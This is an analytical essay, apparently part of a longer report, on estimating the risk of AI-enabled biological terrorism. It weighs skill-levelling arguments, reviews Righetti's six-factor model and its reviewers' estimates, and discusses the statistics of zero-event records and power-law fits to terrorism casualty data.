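A burden of proof tells a court which side to favour when the evidence is inconclusive, but an estimator still has to produce a number. Suppose she takes a rate of one large attack per thousand years from the record, and thinks there is a 90% chance that AI leaves it unchanged and a 10% chance that AI raises it tenfold. Her estimate is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.0019 attacks a year. This is nearly double the historical rate, even though she thinks AI probably changes nothing.

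## The case that the record stops applying when AI lowers the skill barrier

The estimator in that last example thought AI might raise the historical rate tenfold, but other writers see no reason to cap the increase there. They think biological attacks have been rare because few people have had both the knowledge to carry one out and the wish to kill on that scale. If an AI system could replace the expert, anybody who wanted such a weapon would have the knowledge too, and the past rate would be a poor guide to the future.

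### Motive and ability

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind AI developers' safety frameworks, makes this argument in an appendix to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He writes that few people know how to make any particular chemical or biological weapon, and that "the overlap with people who would want to is even smaller". He thinks an expert might be able to coach a relative novice from a distance, in which case a model as good as the expert could coach anyone with access to it. Karnofsky calls this a hypothesis and suggests testing it by giving novices a human expert to consult on harmless laboratory tasks and seeing how much further they get. Researchers could run this test before any AI system was capable enough to coach novices this way.

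*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating the risk of events that have never happened, restates his argument as a claim about two populations with "little to no overlap".

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, goes further in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), suggesting that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably lacks the skill and patience for anything larger. Amodei fears that AI will "break the correlation" by raising the loner's ability to that of a trained virologist.

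Amodei credits the idea to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned about 25 years earlier that new technologies would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Nothing on that scale has happened since, so Joy's warning could be counted among the failed ones. Amodei answers that advances in biology have lowered the barrier a good deal, but that an attacker still needs enormous expertise.

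Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against a negative correlation between ability and the desire to attack. Amodei replies that only able people succeed at difficult attacks, whatever the pattern in the wider population. A study of successful attackers would therefore miss less able people who would attack if they could. The reply is convincing for difficult attacks, but it does less to explain why people who use guns or simple bombs are often well educated too.

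The argument does not depend on the negative correlation. Karnofsky cites an estimate that about 30,000 people have the laboratory skills to make one kind of virus, though he adds that others might put the number lower. Peppin and colleagues used about the same figure to argue that attacks may stay unlikely. Karnofsky instead reasons that because so few people have these skills now, AI could give them to many more.

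In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022), a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguishes extremists, who want a virus capable of causing a pandemic so they can threaten others with it, from "zealots," who want to use it. He roughly estimates that there are more than 1,000 zealots and thinks nobody can deter them. Even if skill had no connection with motive, the expected overlap between 1,000 zealots and 30,000 skilled people in a population of eight billion would be 1,000 × 30,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or about 0.004 people, so there would almost certainly be nobody in both groups.

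Skill and the intent to kill are not distributed independently. Esvelt expects that a modern equivalent of the Unabomber, the mathematician who mailed bombs to strangers for nearly two decades, would probably seek training in virology. If a few zealots do that, skill and intent overlap more than they would by chance, and the historical rate already includes some of the danger.

Esvelt (2021) had made a starker version of the point to the US Congress. He said that, as far as anyone knew, "zero" actors had access to a credible pandemic-class weapon, but that "thousands" were likely to get one in the near future. His reasoning concerned biotechnology rather than AI. He estimated that a technique from a leading laboratory takes about five years to reach undergraduates and 12 or 13 to reach high-school students, and he worried that researchers would publish details of viruses that nobody had yet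 identified as dangerous. If he is right, the historical rate would become less useful over time even without AI. He did not think a civilisation-threatening attack especially likely, but he considered even a tiny chance of one intolerable.

### Large numbers of people

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from common household materials. He thinks hundreds of people would then each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. An analyst working just before the discovery would have found no case of an individual destroying a city, and that record would have been useless for predicting what came next.

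Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". He argues that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause destruction on this scale, so a large enough population will include somebody who does. If the means are easy enough to get, some of those people will have them. He also expects the idea to spread once one person has acted on it, so more people might be willing after the first attack.

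The size of the world's population guarantees a willing attacker only if the share of willing people is not too small, and Bostrom gives no figure for that share. If one person in 100 million is willing, there are about 80 such people in the world, but at one in 100 billion there is probably nobody.

He describes how ease and damage trade off. If five semi-skilled people working for a year could make one small nuclear device, he thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a biological agent that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. So it might be enough for AI to bring a very destructive attack within reach of a small determined group, without making it easy for everybody.

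Bostrom is discussing events far larger than most mass-casualty attacks, ones that kill at least 15% of the world's population or cut global economic output by more than half for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether any technology would make such a disaster extremely likely by default, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none would.

### Identical records and different futures

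Past attacks are evidence only about the number of people willing to attempt an attack multiplied by each one's chance of success. Success here requires having the skill, escaping the police and causing mass deaths.

In one hypothetical world, 20 people a year are willing to attempt an attack, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. In another, 0.2 people a year are willing (one every five years), and each has a 1 in 100 chance. Both worlds average 0.002 successful attacks a year, or one every 500 years.

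| | Many willing, little skill | Few willing, more skill |
|---|---|---|
| Willing people per year | 20 | 0.2 |
| Chance of success before AI | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Attacks per year before AI | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Chance of no attack in 50 years | 90% | 90% |
| Attacks per year if AI raises everyone's chance to 1 in 10 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Attacks per year if AI multiplies everyone's chance by 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

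Fifty years without an attack would be equally unsurprising in both worlds. If AI then raised each person's chance of success to 1 in 10, the first world would have two attacks a year and the second would have one every 50 years. Once everyone has the same chance of success, the new rate depends only on how many people are willing to attack, not on the old rate.

An estimator who can't tell whether few or many people are willing to attempt an attack should give some weight to both possibilities. If she is 90% confident that few are willing, she should expect 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 2, or about 0.22 attacks a year, once AI has raised everyone's chance of success to 1 in 10. That is more than 100 times the historical rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that many people are willing.

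In the last row of the table, AI makes each attacker ten times as likely to succeed, and both worlds end up at 0.02. This case helps the argument less, because the estimator can multiply the historical rate by ten without knowing how many people are willing to attack. The record stops being useful only if AI brings people's chances of success closer together instead of multiplying them all by the same factor. Karnofsky and Amodei both imagine this kind of levelling, in which an unskilled person acquires something like an expert's ability. Trials could help settle which effect AI has by reporting results separately by participants' starting skill.

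Records of failed plots also give some indication of how many people are willing to attack. Binder's count of biological plots and attacks since 1990 is fewer than four a year, so if 20 people a year were trying, most of them would have left no public trace. Amodei thinks the relevant people mostly aren't trying yet. He predicts that a substantial number of people with the motive but little ability would begin to attack if AI removed that limit, as already happens with crimes that need little skill.

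Carpenter and colleagues call the general mistake the "Lucretius problem", the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb's phrase for assuming that nothing worse than the worst event on record can happen. They also worry about the opposite error, because a frightening story can make an event seem more probable than it is. They propose that one group write the scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probabilities and losses. None of the writers discussed here followed that procedure, and the 20 willing people in the table are only an illustration.

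### What the argument takes for granted

The rate jumps as it does in the first world only if lack of skill was the main thing stopping willing people. The best objection is that other obstacles may be almost as hard to overcome. Suppose the 1 in 10,000 chance of success combines a 1 in 100 chance of having the skill with a 1 in 100 chance of getting past everything else, such as obtaining materials and holding a group together. Perfect advice would then raise the chance of success only to 1 in 100, and the first world would have 0.2 attacks a year instead of two. Karnofsky accepts that strict enough controls on materials could make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert help. Aum Shinrikyo failed with biological weapons despite having money and trained scientists.

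The argument also assumes that the number of willing people won't fall when the means become available. Amodei himself raises the best objection to this. He says biological weapons might infect the attacker, are hard to aim at particular people and don't suit the military fantasies of many violent men, and the work might take months of patience that most disturbed people lack. He also notes that killers seem to copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common later, although no new technology explains the change.

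Amodei nevertheless calls this "very flimsy protection". Fashions can change, and the hijackers of 11 September 2001 showed that ideological terrorists will put a great deal of time and effort into an attack. Bostrom's point about imitation also suggests that the first successful attack might make others less reluctant. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one became widely possible, but he is concerned about the total risk across millions of people over a few years.

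Finally, the argument assumes that defences stay roughly as they are. Bostrom states this explicitly. His hypothesis applies to a world where the police cannot reliably stop small groups and countries cannot reliably act together. The objection is that people respond to danger by improving their defences. AI companies can block requests for help, governments can tighten controls on materials, and an attacker who needs weeks or months of advice from a commercial model gives its developer many chances to notice.

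Amodei, whose company blocks such requests, doubts this will be enough. Some developers have no comparable safeguards, and he fears competition will push others to drop theirs to save money. He also thinks defenders are at a disadvantage in biology, because a disease spreads by itself while vaccines and treatments take time to organise. Esvelt is more hopeful. He thinks early detection, better protective equipment and germ-killing lights could protect countries even against deliberate releases for a tiny fraction of existing defence budgets, although governments would first have to fund and install them.

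## Using the record for some factors and not others

Someone who finds both arguments partly convincing can split the estimate into factors and decide for each one whether the record still applies. Past plots are evidence of how many people want to kill on a large scale and how often the authorities stop them, and that evidence keeps some value even when a chatbot can teach laboratory work. Past plots are much weaker evidence of what an unskilled person could do with such a chatbot. Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, is the fullest example of this approach.

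He estimates only attacks in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. He leaves out states, organised groups and agents that don't spread between people, such as anthrax, because he thinks they need separate analysis. He concentrates on people without expertise because better-resourced groups can plausibly carry out such an attack already, so AI would make less difference to them. His figures therefore cover only part of the risk of biological terrorism, and a smaller part of the risk of AI misuse.

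### What each factor rests on

Righetti's model multiplies six factors. For the first four, he gives separate values for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject ("graduates" below), and everyone else.

| Factor | PhDs | Graduates | Others | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Counts |
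| Chance of laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.05% | Judgement |
| Chance of success outside the laboratory | 65% | 26% | 26% | Analogies, adjusted by judgement |
| Intent rate, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Analogies and judgement |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Judgement |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Analogy with natural epidemics |

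The number of people is the firmest input. He starts with American statistics, which show about 3,000 relevant PhDs and 438,000 bachelor's degrees a year. He adds up the working-age cohorts, allowing for smaller past classes and fading skills, keeps the share who could afford the equipment, and multiplies by about four to cover the rest of the world. He still uses some judgement, raising his calculated total of about 100,000 PhDs to 150,000 after comparing it with private sources.

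Data on natural epidemics are also plentiful, although nobody knows how closely a deliberate one would resemble them. Most of the estimates he compares put the average death toll of an epidemic between 1 million and 4.5 million. If he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million, so much of the expected harm comes from a few enormous events.

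Laboratory success is much harder to estimate. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought even a biology PhD would struggle with a virus outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources. He knew of no public study that had tested novices on such work. As a check, he borrowed error rates from surgery, gliding and pipetting. If an expert goes wrong 3% of the time at each of 14 hard steps, their chance of finishing is 65%. But other error rates put that chance anywhere from 9% to 97%, so the check does not narrow the estimate much.

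Success also depends on how long people keep trying. He compared bomb plots with diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships, and concluded that about half of those still trying give up each time the effort required doubles. Of the people willing to spend a month on an attack, 32% would last three months and 8% a year. He combined these figures with estimates from a survey of experts and superforecasters (generalists selected for their record of accurate forecasts), which also supplied some of his other inputs. The median respondent gave a graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after a year. About 63% of the predicted successes among graduates therefore come from the few who persist for at least a year. To help most novices, an AI system would have to make success achievable in three to six months, before they gave up.

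Righetti uses the terrorism record most directly to estimate the chance of success in the steps outside laboratory work. Those steps are getting materials, setting up a working laboratory, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. He starts from the rate of about 20% that he drew from START's CBRN database and takes bounds from other difficult crimes. His lower bound is the share of known plots against US presidents since the Second World War that injured their target (2 of 32), and his upper bound is the share of sophisticated heists that succeeded (18 of 23). He then raises the estimate, because someone who has managed the laboratory work is probably more capable or determined than the average plotter.

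For this factor, his text gives 50% for less-trained people who have got that far, but his tables use 26%. Using 50% would nearly double the number of able people in those groups. His summary tables also label the row as the share of people who would be stopped, but the calculation works only if it is the share who get through.

The intent rates come from past CBRN plots, comparisons with other rare kinds of violence and considerable judgement. The estimated chance that a release becomes an epidemic rests almost entirely on judgement. Righetti gives a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks the right design and an 80% chance that it then spreads. These multiply to 16%, which he states as roughly 20%. He relied heavily on private conversations with experts and left out the details because they are sensitive.

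The terrorism record is useful for estimating only two of the six factors, intent and success outside the laboratory, though it helps a little with persistence. Righetti rates the public evidence on intent as low, but he thinks governments with access to unpublished cases could do better.

### From the inputs to the baseline

Righetti first works out how many people could both make a virus and get past the obstacles outside the laboratory. He then multiplies each group by its intent rate to get the chance that, in a given year, one of those people makes a serious attempt, which he defines as at least a month of effort.

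| Group | Able people | Intent rate per million a year | Chance of an attempt per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs | 22,000 | 0.3 | 0.66% |
| Graduates | 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.30% |
| Others | 49,000 | 0.01 | 0.05% |
| Total | 171,000 | | 1.01% |

If an attack has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, the estimated risk of an epidemic is about 0.2% a year, or one in 500 years. PhDs account for about two-thirds of that risk, although they make up less than a thousandth of the people in the model.

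Multiplying the sizes of the three groups by the intent rates implies that about 2.6 people a year worldwide try, including those who have no chance of succeeding. Roughly one in 260 of them would be able to carry out the attack. The total is between those in the two hypothetical worlds compared earlier, which had 20 and 0.2 willing people a year.

Righetti's headline figure is 0.15%, slightly lower than 0.2%. He puts a 90% chance on the true value lying between 0.02% and 1.4%. Both the figure and the interval come from a simulation that drew a value for each input from the range he considered plausible, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times. The headline figure is the median result.

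The median is lower because the ranges are lopsided. The number of able PhDs, for example, could be from 2,000 to 66,000. The 22,000 in the table seems to be an average, which the highest values pull up, and the median is probably nearer 11,000. For all three groups together, the simulated median is 89,000 able people instead of 171,000. The risk falls by less than this because in many simulations at least one group is unusually dangerous and raises the total.

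The number of deaths is skewed in the same way. He reports 2,000 "expected" deaths a year, with an interval of 146 to 35,000, but 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750. The 2,000 appears to be another simulated median. Expected deaths are normally a mean, which gives full weight to rare catastrophes. If the results follow roughly the same kind of skewed curve as his inputs, the mean is about 8,000 a year. The mean is the right figure for weighing the harm against the cost of a safeguard, so his headline figure probably understates the baseline about fourfold on his own assumptions.

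### What AI changes in the model

Righetti supposes that two trials have produced worrying results and asks what would follow if nobody added safeguards. He does not predict when AI will become dangerous. In the first trial, 10 more in every 100 graduates complete a demanding virology procedure within three months when they have the newest AI systems than when they have the internet and AI from 2023. In the second, graduates using AI write attack plans that judges score 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study.

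The simulated number of able people then rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the median chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05% a year, with an interval of 0.15% to 12.75%. Risk rises sevenfold, less than the elevenfold rise in able people, because most of the newly able people belong to groups with low intent rates.

Only part of this sevenfold rise comes from skill. He also doubles the intent rate for graduates and for people without science degrees, reasoning that more people would try if they knew AI had improved their chances. The rounded inputs in his summary table let us separate the effects. They multiply to 0.16% for the baseline and 1.14% for the AI scenario, close to his simulated medians.

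| Inputs changed, added one row at a time | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' laboratory success from 20% to 40%, and others' from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
| Intent rate doubled for graduates and others | 1.14% |

Without the higher intent rates, the risk rises to about 0.7%, a little over four times the baseline, instead of 1.1%. The doubled intent rates therefore account for nearly half of the increase. On the scale of his simulated median, the increase in skill alone would raise the risk to about 0.6%.

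The laboratory trial would measure only the change in the second row, so Righetti has to guess how much the same system would help PhDs and people without science degrees. A ten-point gain for graduates in the trial would be direct evidence for roughly a threefold increase in risk. The rest of the estimated increase depends on assumptions that the trial would not test.

The intent assumption is reasonable, since people may be more willing to attempt something that looks achievable, but there is no evidence that the rate would double rather than stay the same or rise tenfold. The assumption also has a large effect on the simulated death toll. Raising graduates' laboratory success to 10% alone leaves the toll below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising their intent rate to one in a million alone leaves it below 33,000, but raising both takes it above 100,000.

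He leaves his estimate of success outside the laboratory unchanged, even though the scenario includes an AI that is good at planning attacks. He had set this factor high because the few people who manage the laboratory work today are probably exceptional. If AI helps less exceptional people through the laboratory stage, they will be worse at everything else, and he assumes that this roughly cancels the help AI gives them with planning.

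The AI scenario is an example of the levelling discussed earlier. PhDs are 20 times as likely as graduates to succeed in the laboratory in the baseline, but less than four times as likely in the AI scenario. Graduates' share of the risk rises from about a fifth in the rounded baseline to about 60%, so their intent rate matters far more.

Righetti estimates 14,000 deaths a year in the AI scenario, with an interval of roughly 1,000 to 305,000. The mean would again be about four times higher, at nearly 60,000. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, using the US government's figure for the value of a life, and concludes that AI systems with these abilities would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. In a further scenario, AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3%, but deaths reach 52,000 a year, mostly because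 he assumes each epidemic would kill four times as many people.

### How the reviewers changed the numbers

In March and April 2025, six biosecurity and security specialists and five superforecasters went through the model and entered their own values. Righetti asked them for a final estimate that could differ from the one the model implied.

| | Baseline chance per year | Chance per year with AI | Baseline deaths per year | Deaths per year with AI |
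|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| All reviewers, median | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Experts only, median | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5,000 | 7,000 |

The experts also expected AI to make far fewer additional people capable than Righetti did. Their median rose from 75,000 to 350,000, while Righetti's estimate rose from 89,000 to 981,000. One reviewer could not see AI solving the technical problems for a lone attacker, and another thought the effect might be stronger than others believed. Three had doubts about raising the intent rate, and one of them called it too speculative.

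The reviewers' agreement with Righetti is weaker support than it looks, because they had read his draft, with his estimates and reasons, and probably started from his numbers. They also saw a summary of one another's answers before making any final changes. Righetti accepts that he gave up independence to get better-informed answers. The reviewers also disagreed much more than the medians suggest, and in several cases one person's whole range lay above another's.

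### Objections

The most obvious complaint is that the estimates are too uncertain. The top of the baseline interval is 70 times the bottom, and the top of the AI interval is 85 times the bottom. The baseline's upper end, 1.4%, is higher than the median with AI, but this overlap doesn't mean that AI might make no difference, because the same unknown intent rates drive both estimates. If those rates are all ten times too high, correcting them lowers both risks tenfold and leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

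The ratio is therefore more reliable than either level, but it still depends on how the risk divides between the groups. Righetti assigns PhDs ten times the intent rate of graduates, partly because they are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed. Amodei, as described earlier, suspects the opposite. Four of the reviewers thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, and two argued the reverse.

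If all three groups had the graduates' intent rate of 0.03 per million, the baseline, with the rounded inputs, would fall from 0.16% to about 0.07% a year. The AI scenario, with better skills but no change in intent, would stay at about 0.7%, so AI would have raised the risk about ninefold instead of fourfold. This dispute therefore matters little for estimating how dangerous the world would become, but it matters a lot to a developer who wants to know how much of the danger its model caused.

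Correlations within each group are harder to handle. The model applies the same intent rate to the one graduate in a hundred who would succeed in the laboratory as to the 99 who would fail. It adjusts for the link between laboratory skill and success elsewhere only by hand. One reviewer said the two were too intertwined to separate, and several others doubted whether success elsewhere was a useful factor. Righetti kept the correlations out of the formula so that readers could follow and change it, and an online version lets them enter their own values.

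Jackson and colleagues describe an alternative, the Bayesian network, which models how the probability of each event depends on the others and can update them all as new evidence arrives. Such a network could account for skilled attackers being harder to catch and also more or less willing to attack. But it needs many more inputs, and they note that it is already hard to get well-calibrated estimates from experts. Because there are so few past cases, using a network would probably mean replacing one crude assumption with many guesses.

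A different objection is that nobody should quantify this risk yet, or at least not use the numbers to decide what a company must do. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to set common minimum thresholds that outsiders could audit. Their formula, which is close to Righetti's, multiplies the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm expected without AI. For biology, they concluded that the evidence was "too thin to support a quantitative floor", and used the formula only to identify what was missing. For cyber attacks, they could start from an estimate of about $500 billion in harm a year, but had to assume most of the other inputs.

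The difference arises largely because criminals attack computers every day and those attacks can be counted, whereas no lone attacker is known to have started an epidemic. The biological risk without AI therefore has to be estimated with a model, and the extra risk from AI is the difference between two such estimates. That is a serious problem for an enforceable threshold, because a company could change its result tenfold by choosing a different intent rate from within Righetti's interval.

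Righetti puts the harm in his AI scenario at $10 billion to $1 trillion a year. The width of that range is less of a problem for deciding whether to add a safeguard. If the structure of the model is roughly right, a safeguard that removed most of the added risk and cost a few hundred million dollars a year would be worth having even at the bottom of the range.

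## How much a nearly empty record can say

Righetti's ranges are wide partly because the event he estimates has never happened. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist in the past fifty years has started an epidemic or killed even a thousand people with a biological weapon. That record is good evidence against a high rate, but poor evidence on whether to expect such an attack once a century or once a millennium, a tenfold difference in risk.

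### Zero events in fifty years

If the chance of a large biological attack were 6% every year, the chance of fifty years without one would be 0.94^50, or about 5%. Statisticians often treat a rate as implausible if it would have produced the observed record less than 5% of the time, so fifty years without an attack put the upper limit at about 6% a year. The rule of three gives the same answer by dividing three by the number of years without an attack. It works because a process that produces three events on average will produce none about 5% of the time.

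Estimating the yearly chance of an attack, rather than just an upper limit on it, requires combining the years without an attack with a prior. The two standard priors for people without an opinion give different estimates. Laplace's rule treats every yearly chance from 0 to 100% as equally plausible beforehand, while the Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and 100%. Both amount to adding a small imaginary record to the real one. A prior based on some other argument, such as a model of how hard an attack is, can work the same way.

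| Prior | Imaginary record it adds | Estimate after 50 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | One attack in 2 years | 1.9% a year |
| Jeffreys prior | Half an attack in 1 year | 1.0% a year |
| A model that predicts one attack per millennium | One attack in 1,000 years | 0.095% a year |

The last estimate is a twentieth of the first, although all three use the same fifty years. Laplace's rule is hard to defend here because it implies that, before seeing any history, one should expect an attack every other year. But rejecting it for that reason relies on a view about terrorism that did not come from the years without attacks.

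The table below shows how likely a quiet period is at different rates.

| True chance per year | Chance of 50 quiet years | Chance of 3 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 73% |
| 1% | 61% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 99.7% |

Someone who initially thought annual rates of 1% and 0.1% equally likely would, after fifty years without an attack, put 61% on the lower rate and 39% on the higher. It would take about 330 years without an attack for the evidence to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1. A fifty-year record does little to narrow Righetti's baseline interval of 0.02% to 1.4% a year, because the chance of fifty years without an attack is 99% at the bottom of the interval and still 49% at the top.

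People often argue that AI hasn't raised the risk because chatbots have been available for years without a catastrophe, but the last column of the table shows that this is weak evidence. If AI had raised the yearly chance of an attack from 0.1% to 1% three years ago, the chance of three years without one would have fallen only from 99.7% to 97%. By the 5% standard, three years without an attack rule out only yearly chances above about 63%. An attack would be much stronger evidence, because it is about ten times as likely in any given year at the higher rate. So an estimator who waits for the record to show that AI has raised the risk will probably learn it from an attack.

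All of this assumes a constant rate. White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, gives the example of American presidents. No president had been assassinated by 1864, so a forecaster relying on history would have expected no assassinations over the next forty years. Three presidents were then assassinated between 1865 and 1901. A forecaster in 1902 who extended that rate would have expected about five assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was one. In 1864, the rule of three would have put the upper limit at about 4% a year, but the rate over the next 37 years was about 8%.

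### Estimating large attacks from small ones

Another approach uses the thousands of smaller attacks to estimate the chance of an enormous one. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied nearly 11,000 attacks since 1968 that had killed or injured at least one person. The deadly ones killed about four people on average, but the worst, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749. Sizes like these are heavy-tailed, meaning that events hundreds of times larger than the average are rare but much more common than they would be if sizes followed a bell curve, as people's heights do. By the paper's calculation, if American heights were heavy-tailed in the same way, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

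Above about a dozen deaths, the sizes of terrorist attacks followed a power law. In a power law, a tenfold increase in size always divides the frequency by the same amount. With the exponent found for terrorism, about 2.4, attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 25 times rarer than those that kill at least 10, and attacks that kill at least 1,000 are another 25 times rarer. The pattern held for guns, fire and explosives and lasted through the end of the Cold War. Clauset and colleagues concluded that the largest attacks need no special explanation. They also adapted a standard model of how often countries suffer attacks so that it predicted deaths, and its highest prediction for any attack was below ten.

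Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used this regularity to estimate how likely an attack as deadly as 11 September was. They took a database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the New York attack so that it could not influence the result. Of the rest, 994 had killed ten or more people. On a power law with an exponent of 2.4, about one in 2,600 such attacks kills at least 2,749 people, the toll in New York. The expected number among 994 is therefore 0.38, which gives a 32% chance of at least one.

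That is a simplified version of the method. For their main estimates, they drew 10,000 random samples from the data, fitted a curve to each and averaged the results. The spread of those results showed how much the estimate varied. They repeated this with two other curves that fall off faster at large sizes.

| Curve | Chance of at least one attack that large, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
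| Power law, starting at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, with the starting point also estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The paper's main range is 11 to 35%. The estimate based on START's Global Terrorism Database was 53%, with an interval of 12 to 85%, so the choice of dataset mattered as well as the choice of curve. None of these figures makes 11 September look like a freak event. The estimate from attacks before 1998, which were mainly international, was 48%. At least in hindsight, this method would have been a better guide in July 2001 than Larry Johnson's argument that terrorism was becoming less deadly.

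Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack as large as 9/11 between 2012 and 2021. They put it at 4 to 12% if the world had about 400 deadly attacks a year, 19 to 46% with 2,000, and 64 to 94% with 10,000. No attack usually counted as terrorism was that large in those years; the murders near Tikrit in 2014 came closest. This is a weak test of the forecasts, because even the middle one implied a 54 to 81% chance of a decade without such an attack.

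### Objections to the curve

In another comment published with the paper, Mohler (2013) looked at explosives, which had the highest estimate of any weapon, a 37% chance of an attack on the scale of 11 September over the forty years. He found that the fitted line missed the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings, because the method mainly fits the middle of the range, where most of the data are. When he let the curve bend at 80 deaths, the estimate fell to about 4%.

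Mohler chose the bend by eye, and only 43 attacks lay beyond it. His test only weakly favoured the bent curve (p = 0.07). Still, a ninefold change that depends on 43 attacks shows how little data there is at the sizes that matter.

Mohler also objected that a power law has no maximum. The fitted curve gave a 5% chance that the deadliest attack in the sample would kill more than about 12,000 people, and a 1% chance of more than 37,000 deaths. He asked whether an attack with knives or guns could kill that many people. Schoenberg (2013) suggested a curve that tapers off at large sizes, which fits some earthquake records better than a plain power law. Schoenberg thought that with this curve, 11 September might be an outlier after all.

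Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method's 90% intervals on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. The intervals contained that answer about 90% of the time in four of six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two, so the published intervals may be too narrow.

Gill (2013) doubted that one unchanging process produced forty years of attacks. Home-grown terrorism in Western Europe declined steeply after groups such as the Provisional IRA and Baader-Meinhof disappeared, while terrorism increased in India and the former Soviet bloc. Clauset and Woodard had accepted that the assumption of an unchanging process could not strictly hold, but they thought it reasonable for the whole world over several decades.

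Clauset and Woodard (2013), in their *Rejoinder*, defended the simple curve because it is the only one with a published explanation of how terrorism would produce it. More flexible curves can also fit chance features of a few dozen events. They conceded that modern statistics offers no clear rule for choosing between curves that fit about equally well but give conflicting answers. Choosing between Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior poses the same difficulty when there are no events at all, because the data allow several answers and an estimator has to choose between them on other grounds.

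### From bombs to contagious agents

Clauset and Woodard estimated a 2.3% chance (interval 0 to 8.5%) of at least one chemical or biological attack on the scale of 11 September over the forty years. That is roughly 0.06% a year. They explained that such attacks can be very large but have been rare at every size.

This figure rests on only 19 chemical or biological attacks in Clauset and colleagues' 2007 data. Aum Shinrikyo's nerve-agent attack in Tokyo accounted for 5,012 of the roughly 5,200 casualties, a count they warned was too high. The other 18 attacks averaged 11 casualties. The fitted exponent was 1.5, so low that the average attack size would be infinite if the curve continued forever. Without the Tokyo attack, the fitted curve would be very different.

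Bombs and contagious agents kill in different ways. A bomb kills people near it, so crowd size and the amount of explosive limit the deaths. Chemical agents and toxins have similar limits, because the attacker has to expose each victim. With a contagious agent, most victims would catch the disease from other victims. The outbreak dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average, but if each infects more than one, it can keep growing until immunity or public health measures stop it. Attacks of this kind might therefore either fail almost completely or kill enormous numbers of people, with few outcomes in between, and a curve fitted to the sizes of bombings would not show that pattern.

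Clauset and colleagues proposed an explanation for the power law. The longer plotters prepare, the more people they could kill, but the more likely they are to give up or be arrested. If potential deaths grow at a steady percentage rate while the chance of getting that far shrinks at a steady percentage rate, attack sizes follow a power law. In this model, an exponent of 2.4 means that about 38% of plots survive each doubling of the potential death toll. If 50% survived, attacks at least as deadly as 11 September would make up about nine times as large a share of attacks that kill ten or more people. An AI system that shortened preparation could therefore have a large effect on the biggest attacks even if it hardly changed the small ones.

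In this explanation, the choice of weapon may also limit the number of possible deaths, and a weapon that spreads by itself would raise that limit. The 2007 paper warned that the right policies might break the pattern it had found. A new technology might also break it, by making attacks deadlier. But the curve held through four decades of political and technical change, which is some reason to trust it for bombs and guns.

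### Attempts that nobody counts

Schoenberg thought it unlikely that many large attacks were missing from the data, though people may disagree about whether to call a massacre terrorism or war. So there has probably been no successful large biological attack. The main exception would be a release that officials mistook for a natural outbreak, as they did with the Oregon poisoning for about a year.

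Gill pointed out that terrorism databases consist mostly of attacks that took place, so failed attempts are underrepresented. Plotters cancel or change their plans, and governments sometimes have reasons not to report the plots they stop. An analyst who studies only recorded attacks has selected cases by their outcome, which social scientists normally try to avoid.

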